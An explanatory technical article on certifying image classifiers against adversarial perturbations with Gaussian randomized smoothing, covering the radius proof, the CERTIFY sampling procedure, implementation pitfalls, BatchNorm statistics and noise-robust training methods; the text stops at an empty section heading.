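# Randomized smoothing with Gaussian noise: certified accuracy at a radius and the effect of adapting BatchNorm statistics

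## What smoothing a classifier with Gaussian noise means

Randomized smoothing builds an image classifier whose answers provably stay the same under small alterations of the input. It runs an ordinary neural network on many copies of an image, each with different random noise added, and returns the most common label. The share of copies with that label determines a distance within which no alteration can change the answer. Many image networks contain BatchNorm layers, which rescale the network's internal values using averages stored during training, and these averages matter a good deal when the input is noisy.

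### Adversarial perturbations and their size

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a classifier give a wrong answer. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) shows an example in which a network correctly labels a picture of a panda but mislabels a second picture that a human eye cannot tell from the first. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named such pictures "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They fixed a wrong label and searched for the smallest change to the image that would produce it, keeping every pixel within its permitted range. An exact search is too hard when the classifier is a neural network, so they used an approximate one, which succeeded on every image and every network they tried.

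Random changes do far less harm than adversarial ones. In one of their tests on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, adversarial changes averaging 0.058 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) reduced a small network's accuracy to 0%. The same network's accuracy was 100% under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 95% with a standard deviation of 0.3. A network can therefore be right at nearly every point around an image and still be wrong at a few points that an optimiser can find. Smoothing uses a majority vote over random points around the image, which those few points hardly affect.

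To say how small a perturbation is, one needs a measure of distance. The ℓ2 norm of a perturbation δ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values:

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²)

Here d is the number of values in the image, and each value runs from 0 to 1. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) illustrates the scale of the ℓ2 norm using pixel values from 0 to 255. With a norm of 1.0, an attacker could change one pixel by the full 255, ten pixels by about 80 each, 100 pixels by about 25 each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 each.

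The effect of a perturbation with a given norm also depends on the size of the image. The usual test sets in this field are CIFAR-10, with ten classes and 32 × 32 pixel images, and ImageNet, with a thousand classes and images that networks commonly take at 224 × 224. A perturbation of norm 1.0, spread evenly over all the colour values, changes each value by between four and five levels out of 255 in a CIFAR-10 image and by less than one level in an ImageNet image.

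These changes are small, and many real attacks are larger. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) describes stickers on a stop sign that mislead a classifier, although any driver would still recognise the sign. Changing 1,000 values by 100 levels each gives an ℓ2 norm of about 12, so a guarantee at radius 1.0 does not cover such an attack.

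### Surviving attacks and having a proof

Empirical robustness means that known attacks on a classifier mostly failed when tried. Certified robustness means there is a proof, for a particular input, that no perturbation up to a stated size changes the classifier's label, whatever attack is used.

The first kind of evidence has a poor record. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examined nine defences from a single machine learning conference, all of which claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the network. Seven of them appeared strong because of obfuscated gradients. Most attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which the classifier's error grows fastest, and these defences made it useless or misleading without removing the adversarial examples. Attacks designed to get around this problem broke six of the defences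 completely and one partially. One defence that held up was adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to label them correctly. But Athalye and colleagues note that an attacker needs only one way through, while "a defender must show no attack can succeed", and the evidence for adversarial training is only that attacks so far have had limited success.

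*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argues that defences that add random noise often seem robust mainly because the noise obscures the gradient. Randomized smoothing also adds noise, but the case for it rests on a theorem rather than on attacks having failed.

Before smoothing became popular, robustness was hard to prove for large networks. According to Cohen and colleagues, exact methods, which determine whether a harmful perturbation exists, had not scaled beyond networks of about 100,000 activations. Conservative methods, which either certify an input or decline to, scaled further but had not reached ImageNet, and they typically depended on details of the architecture. Smoothing avoids these problems because it needs only the labels that the network returns.

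### The base classifier, the smoothed classifier and the vote

The ordinary network that labels each noisy copy is the base classifier, f. The noise level, σ, is the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise added to each pixel value, and it stays the same for every input. The smoothed classifier, g, returns the label that f gives most often under this noise:

g(x) = the label c for which P(f(x + η) = c) is largest, with η drawn from N(0, σ²I)

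The notation N(0, σ²I) means that each pixel value receives independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Every certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier g, so the base classifier may remain as easy to fool as before.

For example, suppose we add noise at level 0.5 to 1,000 copies of a cat picture, and f labels 870 of them "cat", 90 "dog", and 40 something else (these counts are invented). Then g returns "cat", and we estimate the top-class probability, p_A, at about 0.87 and the runner-up probability, p_B, at about 0.09. Nobody can compute the exact probabilities for a neural network, so a certificate holds only with a stated level of confidence, such as 99.9%. If the counts had been 310 for "cat" and 290 for "dog", with the rest spread across other labels, they would be too close to determine the top class, and the procedure would abstain.

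The vote resists small perturbations because they barely change the distribution of noisy copies. Shifting the image by δ shifts the whole cloud of copies by δ. Only the noise along δ helps distinguish the old cloud from the new one, and its standard deviation is σ regardless of how many pixels the image has. When ‖δ‖₂ is small compared with σ, the two clouds overlap almost entirely, so no base classifier can label them very differently. With σ = 0.5 and a perturbation of norm 0.1, the probability of any label can change by at most about 8 percentage points. If we take the counts above as exact probabilities, "cat" would keep at least 79% of the votes and "dog" would get at most 17%, so the answer would still be "cat". The certified radius, R, is the distance up to which the sharpest version of this argument guarantees that the answer won't change.

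### Why the base classifier must cope with noise

The theorem holds for any f, but a poor f gives a useless result. If f gives the noisy copies many different labels, no label has a clear lead, and the radius is small or the procedure abstains. If f returned "frog" for every noisy image, the vote would be unanimous and the radius large, but the answer would be wrong for every picture of anything else. A certificate shows that the label is constant around the input, not that it is correct. For g to be both correct and certifiably robust, f has to give the correct label on most noisy copies.

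Networks trained on clean images usually cannot do this. The digit-readers in the MNIST test tolerated noise well, but networks for photographs mostly do not, as accuracy figures from Nandy, Saha and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Bridging the gap between Empirical and Certified Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, show:

| Clean-trained network | No noise | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
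| ImageNet (ResNet-50) | 75.2% | 11.8% | 0.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (ResNet-18) | 95.2% | 10.9% | 10.6% |

Guessing at random would score 0.1% on ImageNet and 10% on CIFAR-10, so at σ = 0.5 very little remains of either network's ability.

Cohen and colleagues explain this by the high dimension of images. The noise changes each pixel value only moderately, but an image has so many pixel values that the total distance is large. For an ImageNet image at σ = 0.5, nearly every noisy copy lies at an ℓ2 distance of about 194 from the original, while certified radii are around 1. Noisy and clean photographs therefore form almost separate populations, and ordinary training includes only the clean ones. A network may still classify noisy photographs well, but ordinary training doesn't teach it to. The usual remedy is to add noise during training.

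The demand for accuracy under noise nonetheless makes smoothing attractive, because robustness to random noise is much easier to achieve than robustness to carefully crafted attacks, as Li, Wang and colleagues (2018) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*. Smoothing uses f's robustness to noise to make g robust to attacks.

### How the guarantee developed

Cao and Gong in 2017, and Liu and colleagues in 2018, proposed techniques similar to voting over noisy copies as heuristic defences, before there was a proof that such voting gives a guarantee.

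The first guarantee came from differential privacy, a theory about publishing results from a database without revealing any single record. A differentially private computation adds enough randomness that a small change to the database shifts the distribution of outputs only slightly. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) treats the image as the database and its pixels as the records. Privacy then limits how much a small perturbation can change the expected score of each label. If the top label would still lead after its score fell and every other score rose by the most this limit allows, no perturbation of that size can change the prediction. The paper's method, PixelDP, was the first certified defence to work at the scale of ImageNet.

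Li and colleagues obtained a stronger guarantee using the Rényi divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. They calculated the minimum divergence between two sets of label probabilities needed to change the most probable label. A small shift of the Gaussian distribution produces less divergence than this minimum, and the certified radius is the size of the largest shift that stays below it.

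Both guarantees were loose, meaning that g was always more robust than they indicated. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues proved a tight guarantee for Gaussian noise and the ℓ2 norm. It is tight in the sense that nobody can certify a larger ℓ2 ball knowing only f's label probabilities under noise, because for any perturbation beyond the radius, some base classifier with the same probabilities has a smoothed label that changes. For the same votes, their radius is much larger than that of Lecuyer and colleagues and moderately larger than that of Li and colleagues. They used it to certify an ImageNet classifier as correct on 49% of test images under any perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below 0.5.

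### What a BatchNorm layer computes

An image network passes its input through a series of layers, and at each stage the image is represented by a stack of grids of numbers, called channels. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced a layer that brings each channel to a standard scale, with the aim of making training faster and less sensitive to its settings. For each number x in a channel the layer computes

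y = γ · (x − μ) / √(v + ε) + β

where μ and v are the mean and variance of that channel. The constant ε prevents division by zero and is 0.00001 by default in PyTorch, a widely used software library. The scale γ and the shift β are learned weights, which training adjusts along with all the others. The mean and variance are not learned in this sense. They are measured, and what they are measured on depends on which of two modes the layer is in.

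In training mode, the layer uses the statistics of the current batch, the group of images going through the network together. With 64 images and a channel of 32 × 32 positions, μ is the average of 65,536 numbers. The output for one image therefore depends partly on which other images are in its batch. The layer also keeps a running mean and variance for later use. By default, each new batch contributes 10% to these values and the previous values contribute 90%, according to PyTorch's *Source code for torch.nn.modules.batchnorm*.

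In evaluation mode, the layer uses stored values, the BatchNorm statistics, instead of statistics from the current batch. It then multiplies each channel by a fixed number and adds another. Ioffe and Szegedy wanted this so that the output for an image would depend on that image alone.

BatchNorm can give quite different outputs for the same input in evaluation mode and training mode. Suppose a channel has a stored mean of 2 and a stored variance of 4, with γ = 1 and β = 0. In evaluation mode, an input of 5 becomes 1.5. In training mode, if the current batch has a mean of 3 and a variance of 9, the same input becomes 0.67. The layers that follow learned their weights on values normalised to a standard scale. Heavy noise makes the test images too different from the training images for the stored statistics to fit, so in evaluation mode these layers no longer receive values on that scale.

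BatchNorm adaptation re-estimates the stored means and variances on images with added noise at level σ and leaves all learned weights unchanged. It tests how much of a network's failure on noisy images comes from outdated statistics alone, and so whether a network trained without noise can serve as a base classifier without retraining.

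## Certifying the prediction for one input

### The radius formula

The guarantee that Cohen and colleagues proved converts two probabilities into a distance. Suppose f labels noisy copies of an input x as A with probability at least p_A, and gives every other label with probability at most p_B, where p_A is at least p_B. Then g returns A at x + δ for every perturbation δ with ‖δ‖₂ < R, where

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

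Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is at most z. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1, and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. Φ⁻¹ is negative for probabilities below one half, and Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p).

In the invented cat picture example, σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.87 and p_B = 0.09. Since Φ⁻¹(0.87) ≈ 1.126 and Φ⁻¹(0.09) ≈ −1.341, R = (0.5/2) × (1.126 − (−1.341)) = 0.25 × 2.467, or about 0.617.

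The theorem holds even if f's outputs are random. It also holds when p_A is only a lower bound and p_B only an upper bound on the true probabilities, and every practical certificate depends on this.

R grows without limit as p_A approaches 1. Gaussian noise can reach any point in space, so f can return A with probability 1 only if it returns A almost everywhere.

The formula does not depend on the number of pixels, but a given radius is a weaker guarantee for a large image than for a small one. Cohen and colleagues show that large images can tolerate more noise, which can make up for this. Averaging each 2 × 2 square of pixels halves the standard deviation of independent noise. A classifier that handles noise level σ on small images can therefore handle 2σ on images twice as wide and tall by first averaging them down, which doubles its certified radius.

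### Proof for two labels

With only two labels, A and B, the smoothed classifier keeps returning A as long as the probability of A stays above 1/2. Fix a perturbation δ, and write X for a noisy copy of the original image and Y for a noisy copy of the perturbed one:

X ~ N(x, σ²I) and Y ~ N(x + δ, σ²I)

We know only that f labels X as A with probability p_A. Many classifiers fit this description, and in the proof we find the one whose probability of predicting A falls the most when Y replaces X.

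The search begins with the ratio of the two densities. At a point z, the density of Y divided by the density of X is

exp( δᵀ(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²) )

The dot product δᵀ(z − x) measures how far z lies from x in the direction of δ, multiplied by ‖δ‖. The ratio depends on z only through this term, so points with the same ratio form a hyperplane perpendicular to δ, and the ratio increases in the direction of δ.

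The worst classifier returns A at points that are common among copies of the original image but rare among copies of the perturbed one, which means the points with the lowest ratio. These points form a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary:

S = { z : δᵀ(z − x) ≤ σ‖δ‖Φ⁻¹(p_A) }

Since δᵀ(X − x) is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ‖δ‖, X falls in S with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A)) = p_A, so the boundary of S matches the known votes.

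To see that no other classifier does worse, let D be the region that some other classifier labels A, and suppose X falls in D with the same probability, p_A. One can turn S into D by removing some points of S and adding some points from outside it. The removed part and the added part have equal probability under X. Let t be the density ratio at the boundary of S. The ratio is at most t on the removed part and above t on the added part, so under Y the added part is at least as probable as the removed part:

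P(Y ∈ D) − P(Y ∈ S) = P(Y in added part) − P(Y in removed part)
≥ t · [P(X in added part) − P(X in removed part)] = 0

If f labels X as A with a probability above p_A, the last bracket is positive and the inequality still holds, so a lower bound on p_A is enough. This argument is the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which statisticians use to find the best test for telling two distributions apart.

It remains to work out how often the worst classifier returns A on the perturbed image. The quantity δᵀ(Y − x) is normal with mean ‖δ‖² and standard deviation σ‖δ‖, and so

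P(Y ∈ S) = Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ )

This exceeds 1/2 exactly when the expression inside Φ is positive, that is, when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The radius for two labels is therefore

R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A)

With more labels, a second half-space on the far side of x gives the worst case for each rival label. A rival's probability can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). Label A stays ahead while Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ is greater than Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ, and solving for ‖δ‖ gives the general formula.

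For the cat picture and a perturbation of norm 0.1, these expressions give "cat" at least 82% of the votes and "dog" at most 13%, slightly better than the earlier rough figures of 79% and 17%. The guaranteed vote share falls slowly at first and then quickly. If p_A is 0.99 and σ is 0.5, the top label is guaranteed at least 97% of the votes at distance 0.25, 91% at 0.5, 63% at 1.0 and 50% at 1.16, where the certificate ends.

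Cohen and colleagues point to a more general result, published soon after theirs. If p is the probability of any given label, moving the image by a distance of σ changes Φ⁻¹(p) by at most 1.

### The CERTIFY procedure

To estimate p_A and compute a radius from it, Cohen and colleagues use a sampling procedure that they call CERTIFY. With their usual settings it runs as follows:

1. Draw n₀ = 100 noisy copies of the image, run f on each, and take the most common label as a guess at the top label.
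2. Draw n = 100,000 fresh noisy copies, run f on each, and count how many get the guessed label. Call this count k.
3. From k and n, compute a lower bound L on the probability of the guessed label, with a failure probability of α = 0.001.
4. If L is at most 1/2, abstain.
5. Otherwise, return the guessed label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(L).

The last step computes the radius with the two-label formula. CERTIFY treats all the other labels as a single rival with probability 1 − L, which makes the certified radius smaller than it could be when the remaining votes are spread over several labels. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) discusses using the probabilities of both the top label and the runner-up instead, and notes that this can certify an input even when p_A is below 1/2.

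The lower bound L comes from a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. It is the smallest probability under which a count of k or more would not be too surprising:

L = the smallest p for which P(Binomial(n, p) ≥ k) > α

L is the upper limit of the values of p_A for which a count of k or more would occur in at most one run in a thousand. The bound is one-sided because overestimating p_A would produce a false certificate, while underestimating it only shortens the radius. In Python, the statsmodels library computes L with `proportion_confint(k, n, alpha=2*alpha, method="beta")[0]`. Alpha is doubled because the function divides it between the two ends of an interval, and CERTIFY uses only the lower end.

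With probability at least 1 − α over the random noise draws, CERTIFY either abstains or returns a label that g predicts everywhere within the stated radius. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, stresses that confidence intervals give no guarantee about any single estimate once it has been computed. At α = 0.001, the 99.9% describes how reliable the procedure is over many runs.

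The guarantee holds even if the first step guesses the wrong label. That label's true probability is at most 1/2, so L exceeds 1/2 in at most one run in a thousand, and the procedure usually abstains. Wrong guesses are also uncommon when the certified radius would be large enough to be useful. When the true split between two labels is 60 to 40, a sample of 100 picks the wrong one about 2% of the time, and the radius lost would have been only about a quarter of σ.

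The guess and the count need separate samples because the Clopper-Pearson bound assumes that the label was chosen before its votes were counted. If the same copies serve both purposes, the winner's count is biased upwards, since a label wins partly by chance. For example, if f returns A and B with probability exactly 1/2 each, no certificate is justified. A label chosen in advance gets an L above 1/2 in at most one run in a thousand, but the winner of the sample gets one whenever either label's count is high enough by chance, which can be twice as often. In CERTIFY, reusing the sample can at most double the error rate in this way, because a label needs more than half the votes to pass and at most two labels can have a serious chance of that. A procedure that bounds the probabilities of many labels from one sample needs a correction for all of them.

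### A worked example

Suppose σ is 0.5 and f gives the guessed label to 99,000 of the 100,000 fresh copies. The observed share is 0.99. The Clopper-Pearson bound at α = 0.001 is about 0.989, and Φ⁻¹(0.989) is about 2.29, so

R ≈ 0.5 × 2.29 ≈ 1.145

If the true probability had been known to be exactly 0.99, the radius would have been 1.163. Allowing for sampling error therefore reduces the radius by less than 2%.

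The same vote share gives a smaller certified radius when it comes from a smaller sample. With 990 votes out of 1,000, the bound falls to about 0.976 and the radius to 0.99. The cat picture got 870 votes out of 1,000, so its bound is about 0.834 and its certified radius about 0.485. The general formula gave a radius of 0.617 when we treated the observed shares as exact.

### Predicting a label without a radius

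A user who wants only the label can use PREDICT, a procedure from Cohen and colleagues that takes less computation. It draws n noisy copies of the input, finds the two most common labels and tests whether their counts are consistent with a fair coin. If the two-sided p-value is at most α, PREDICT returns the more common label. Otherwise it abstains. For example, if 100 copies all receive one of two labels, at least 67 must receive the same label for PREDICT to return it at α = 0.001.

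PREDICT returns a label other than g's true output with probability at most α. It can use the same noisy copies to pick the most frequent class and to test that class's lead over the runner-up, because Hung and Fithian designed the test for this situation.

The saving is large. On ImageNet, with σ = 0.25 and n = 100, a prediction took Cohen and colleagues 0.15 seconds. They found that more copies mainly reduced abstentions:

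| Noisy copies per image | Correct label | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 1% |

Most of the abstentions at n = 100 were on images that g would have labelled wrongly anyway, so they cost little accuracy.

Even inside the certified radius, an attacker could make a deployed system that runs PREDICT refuse to answer, though not give a wrong answer. The certificate guarantees that g keeps its label, but near the edge of the radius that label may lead by only a few votes. In the worked example, the top label gets about 54% of the votes in the worst case at distance 1.1. The label from g is unchanged, but PREDICT with 100 copies would almost always abstain.

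Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a radius within which the top label keeps a comfortable margin. For two labels, the formula from the proof shows that the top-class probability stays at or above 0.75 up to a distance of σ(Φ⁻¹(L) − Φ⁻¹(0.75)), which is 0.81 in the worked example. Within that distance, 100 copies would be enough to decide the label about 97% of the time.

### The largest radius a sample can certify

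Even a unanimous vote does not prove that p_A is 1. If all n copies get the same label, the Clopper-Pearson bound is the value of p for which n votes out of n have probability α. That means pⁿ = α, so L = α^(1/n), and no input can have a certified radius larger than

R_max = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n))

With α = 0.001 and n = 100,000, L is 0.999931 and the ceiling is 3.81σ. The ceiling rises very slowly with the number of copies:

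| Noisy copies, n | Ceiling | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 0.38 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 0.62 | 1.23 | 2.46 |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 0.80 | 1.60 | 3.20 |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 0.95 | 1.91 | 3.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ | 1.09 | 2.17 | 4.35 |

Certifying a radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 noisy copies of the input. Cohen and colleagues give a figure of about 100,000, and *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024) repeats it, but 100,000 copies are too few.

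A stricter α has little effect by comparison. With n still at 100,000, reducing the failure probability from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the ceiling from 3.81σ to 3.64σ.

The ceiling is a quick check on reported results, since a radius above it must come from an error or from different settings. For example, the ImageNet summary table in the paper by Cohen and colleagues lists a certified accuracy of 19% at radius 2.0 with σ = 0.5. The ceiling for that noise level is 1.91, so the entry cannot be right. The detailed results in the appendix show zero at radius 2.0 for σ = 0.5, and 19% for σ = 1.0.

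The ceiling also explains why graphs of certified accuracy fall gradually and then drop abruptly to zero. Voráček attributes part of this drop to the Clopper-Pearson method being more conservative than necessary. Whatever the count, the interval from L to 1 contains every probability above α^(1/n), so for those probabilities it is right 100% of the time, when 99.9% would be enough.

His remedy is to draw one extra random number W between 0 and 1 and to count the outcome "exactly k votes" only with weight W:

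L = the smallest p for which P(Binomial(n, p) > k) + W · P(Binomial(n, p) = k) > α

This bound fails with probability exactly α, and Voráček proves that no valid bound is tighter. It removes the hard ceiling, but the typical gain at large n is small. With 100,000 unanimous votes and W = 0.5, the radius rises from 3.81σ to 3.84σ. The guarantee holds only if the user draws W once and keeps it, rather than picking the best of several draws.

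### What certification costs and how to reduce it

Certifying one image takes 100,100 runs of the base classifier. In 2019, using one NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image with a 110-layer network and 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet image with a ResNet-50. At those speeds, the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images take about 42 hours, and 50,000 ImageNet images would take about 64 days. Cohen and colleagues certified the whole CIFAR-10 test set but only 500 ImageNet images. *RRISE* (2026), an attempt to speed up certification, still uses the 110 seconds as its reference point.

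The simplest economy is to draw fewer copies and accept smaller radii. The certificates remain just as reliable, because the Clopper-Pearson bound allows for the size of the sample. Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, measured the loss on the networks that Cohen and colleagues had published, using every 20th CIFAR-10 test image and every 100th ImageNet one. They found these average radii:

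| Test set and noise level | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.12 | 0.121 | 0.192 | 0.238 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | 0.203 | 0.319 | 0.385 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5 | 0.276 | 0.430 | 0.501 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 1.0 | 0.284 | 0.448 | 0.513 |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.25 | 0.208 | 0.333 | 0.477 |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.5 | 0.326 | 0.602 | 0.734 |
| ImageNet, σ = 1.0 | 0.425 | 0.663 | 0.875 |

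Reducing the number of copies from 10,000 to 1,000 lowers the average radius by 13 to 19% on CIFAR-10 and 18 to 30% on ImageNet. The 18% figure depends on an average radius of 0.602 at 1,000 copies, which looks anomalous. At that noise level, the average radius rises by 28% between 500 and 1,000 copies, compared with 10 or 11% at the other two ImageNet levels. Reducing the number to 100 copies lowers the radius by about half on both test sets.

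Seferis and colleagues also derive a rule of thumb that using n copies instead of unlimited sampling shrinks the average radius by a fraction of about 1.64 · z/√n, where z is 3.09 for α = 0.001. This predicts losses of about 2% at 100,000 copies, 5% at 10,000, 16% at 1,000 and 51% at 100. The measured drop from 10,000 copies to 1,000 is larger than the rule predicts, especially on ImageNet. One likely reason is that the rule uses a normal approximation, which fails for nearly unanimous votes. For an image with a unanimous vote, the same reduction in copies lowers the radius from 3.20σ to 2.46σ, a loss of 23%.

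1,000 copies may therefore be enough for a quick comparison of models at small radii, but they cannot certify any image at a radius above 2.46σ, however robust the prediction is.

A second way to reduce computation is to stop sampling as soon as the answer is clear. Often the user only needs to know whether an image is robust at one chosen radius r, which under the two-label formula means whether p_A exceeds Φ(r/σ). For some images, a handful of copies is enough to show that the answer is no, and the rest of the 100,000 are unnecessary. For others, 100,000 copies are too few to decide, and the user cannot simply draw more and test again because the first test has already used up the permitted failure probability.

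Voráček solves both problems with confidence sequences. A confidence sequence gives an interval after every sample, and with probability at least 1 − α all of these intervals contain the true value, so the user can check the interval and stop sampling at any time. One of his constructions updates the interval only after 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on copies, and allots a failure probability of α/(k(k + 1)) to the k-th update. These probabilities sum to at most α however long the sampling continues.

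For example, if σ and r are both 0.5, p_A must exceed Φ(1), or 0.841. Suppose the first 64 copies drawn after the guess all get the guessed label. The sixth update has a failure probability of α/42, and a one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound at that level is about 0.847, so the image is certified at radius 0.5 after 64 copies instead of 100,000. Images with a p_A close to 0.841 still need very many copies. The method reduces the sampling needed to measure certified accuracy at a single radius, but stopping this early gives little information about how much larger the radius might be.

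*RRISE* lists other ways to reduce sampling, including using fewer noisy copies of easy inputs and reusing information across related classifiers. *Accelerated Smoothing* instead trains a second network, called a surrogate, to predict the class counts that sampling would have produced. This avoids the main computation at test time but loses the guarantee, because the Clopper-Pearson bound holds for counts of actual random draws, and the surrogate may be wrong about any given image by an unknown amount. A radius computed from predicted counts is therefore only an estimate, though it may help in deciding which images to certify fully.

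### Common errors and their symptoms

Microsoft's *core.py* implements both CERTIFY and PREDICT in 117 lines and avoids all the errors described here. It switches the network to evaluation mode before sampling, adds the noise to the image before passing it to the network, and draws separate noisy copies for the guess and the count.

The first check is whether the network was in training mode. If it was, each vote depends on the other copies in its batch, so the votes are not independent answers from one fixed f, as the guarantee requires. The radii then usually change with the batch size by more than chance would explain. Training mode also updates the stored BatchNorm statistics, so a second symptom is a change in accuracy on clean images after certification. Comparing the stored statistics from before and after certification shows whether the network was in training mode.

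Adding noise on the wrong scale is a harder mistake to notice. Many image pipelines subtract a mean from each colour channel and divide by a standard deviation before passing the image to the network. For the first colour channel of CIFAR-10, that standard deviation is 0.247, according to *Source code for aiml.load_data.normalize_datasets*, part of a student project. If the code adds noise with σ = 0.5 after this step, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.12 on the original pixel scale. The reported radii are then about four times too large, so a reported radius of 1.145 is really about 0.28.

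The ceiling does not catch this error, because the radii still stay within 3.81 times the stated σ. A better clue is accuracy that seems too high for the noise level. The noise-trained CIFAR-10 networks of Cohen and colleagues reached 83% accuracy after smoothing at σ = 0.12 and 66% at σ = 0.5. A similar network that scores 83% at a stated σ of 0.5 has probably received much weaker noise. Making the normalisation the first layer of f fixes the error, because the noise is then added to pixels scaled from 0 to 1. Clipping the noisy pixels back to that range does not invalidate the proof, since the clipping counts as part of f.

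Only the code shows whether samples were reused. The algorithm that Seferis and colleagues print, for example, uses the same copies to pick the label and to bound its probability, which can double the failure probability from 0.1% to 0.2%. Rerunning CERTIFY after each abstention, up to ten times, is worse, because the failure probability may be nearly 1% while the reported value is still 0.1%. Using one fixed set of noise vectors for every test image is less serious because each certificate keeps its own failure probability, but an unlucky set can affect many images at once.

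Some code puts the observed share of votes into the formula instead of the lower bound. This error is easy to spot because every unanimous vote then produces an infinite radius.

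## Making the base classifier accurate under noise

To make f accurate under noise, one can train a network on noisy images, or keep a pretrained network and add a component that helps it handle noise. The certificate stays valid either way, because f includes every step from the noisy copy to the label.

### Training on noisy images

Gaussian augmentation is the method that Cohen and colleagues used. It adds fresh noise at level σ to each training image at every step and minimises the average of

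−log F_y(x + δ), with δ drawn from N(0, σ²I)

where F_y is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label y. Each step costs about as much as in ordinary training.

Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses*, explain why noise augmentation reduces accuracy. If the noise is large compared with the distance between two training images with different labels, many noisy copies of one image land where copies of the other are also common, so no classifier can label both sets of copies correctly. Above a critical noise level, the network can learn some labellings of the training set from clean images but not from noisy ones.

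Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, train on adversarial examples for the smoothed classifier. Their method, SmoothAdv, searches within a distance ε of the training image for the point x′ that maximises

−log E[F_y(x′ + δ)]

SmoothAdv estimates the expectation from between one and eight noisy copies, takes several gradient ascent steps on x′, and trains the network on noisy copies of the result. It averages before taking the logarithm because, in the opposite order, the attack could reach a high loss by making the network extremely wrong on a few copies, which hardly changes the vote. Salman and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial training of f gives noticeably worse certificates than SmoothAdv. The drawback of SmoothAdv is the added computation, since with four copies and ten attack steps, each training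 image takes 44 forward and backward passes instead of one.

Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, do without the attack. If the network gave the same output on every noisy copy, the top-class probability would be 1, so they penalise disagreement between copies. With m copies of each image, the loss is

(1/m) Σᵢ [ −log F_y(x + δᵢ) + λ · KL(F̂ ‖ F(x + δᵢ)) ] + η · H(F̂)

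Here F̂ is the average output over the copies, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence KL measures how far each output is from that average. The entropy H is large when F̂ spreads its probability evenly, so the last term encourages F̂ to concentrate its probability on one class. Raising λ increases robustness but lowers accuracy. Two copies per image are enough, so a training step takes about twice as much computation as with Gaussian augmentation. One CIFAR-10 model trained this way was more robust than those from the other methods tested and trained 2.7 times as fast.

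The table gives certified accuracy (%) at several radii for a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The consistency figures are those listed in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025).

| Training method | CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | ImageNet, 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation | 61 | 43 | 32 | 22 | 49 | 37 | 19 |
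| SmoothAdv | 73 | 58 | 48 | 38 | 56 | 45 | 28 |
| Consistency | 68.8 | 58.1 | 48.5 | 37.8 | 50 | 44 | 24 |
| SmoothAdv, extra images | 81 | 63 | 52 | 37 | – | – | – |

Each figure is the best result from several networks, trained and certified at different noise levels up to σ = 1.0. Each noise level has a maximum radius it can certify, which narrows down the level behind each figure. CIFAR-10 figures at radius 1.0 must come from σ = 0.5 or 1.0, and ImageNet figures at radius 2.0 must come from σ = 1.0.

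On CIFAR-10, consistency regularization matches SmoothAdv at radii of 0.5 and above with much less computation, but SmoothAdv remains ahead on ImageNet. Adding the consistency penalty to SmoothAdv raised the average certified radius on CIFAR-10 from 0.785 to 0.816. The extra images in the last row come from pretraining and unlabelled data, and they help most at small radii.

### Putting a denoiser in front of a pretrained classifier

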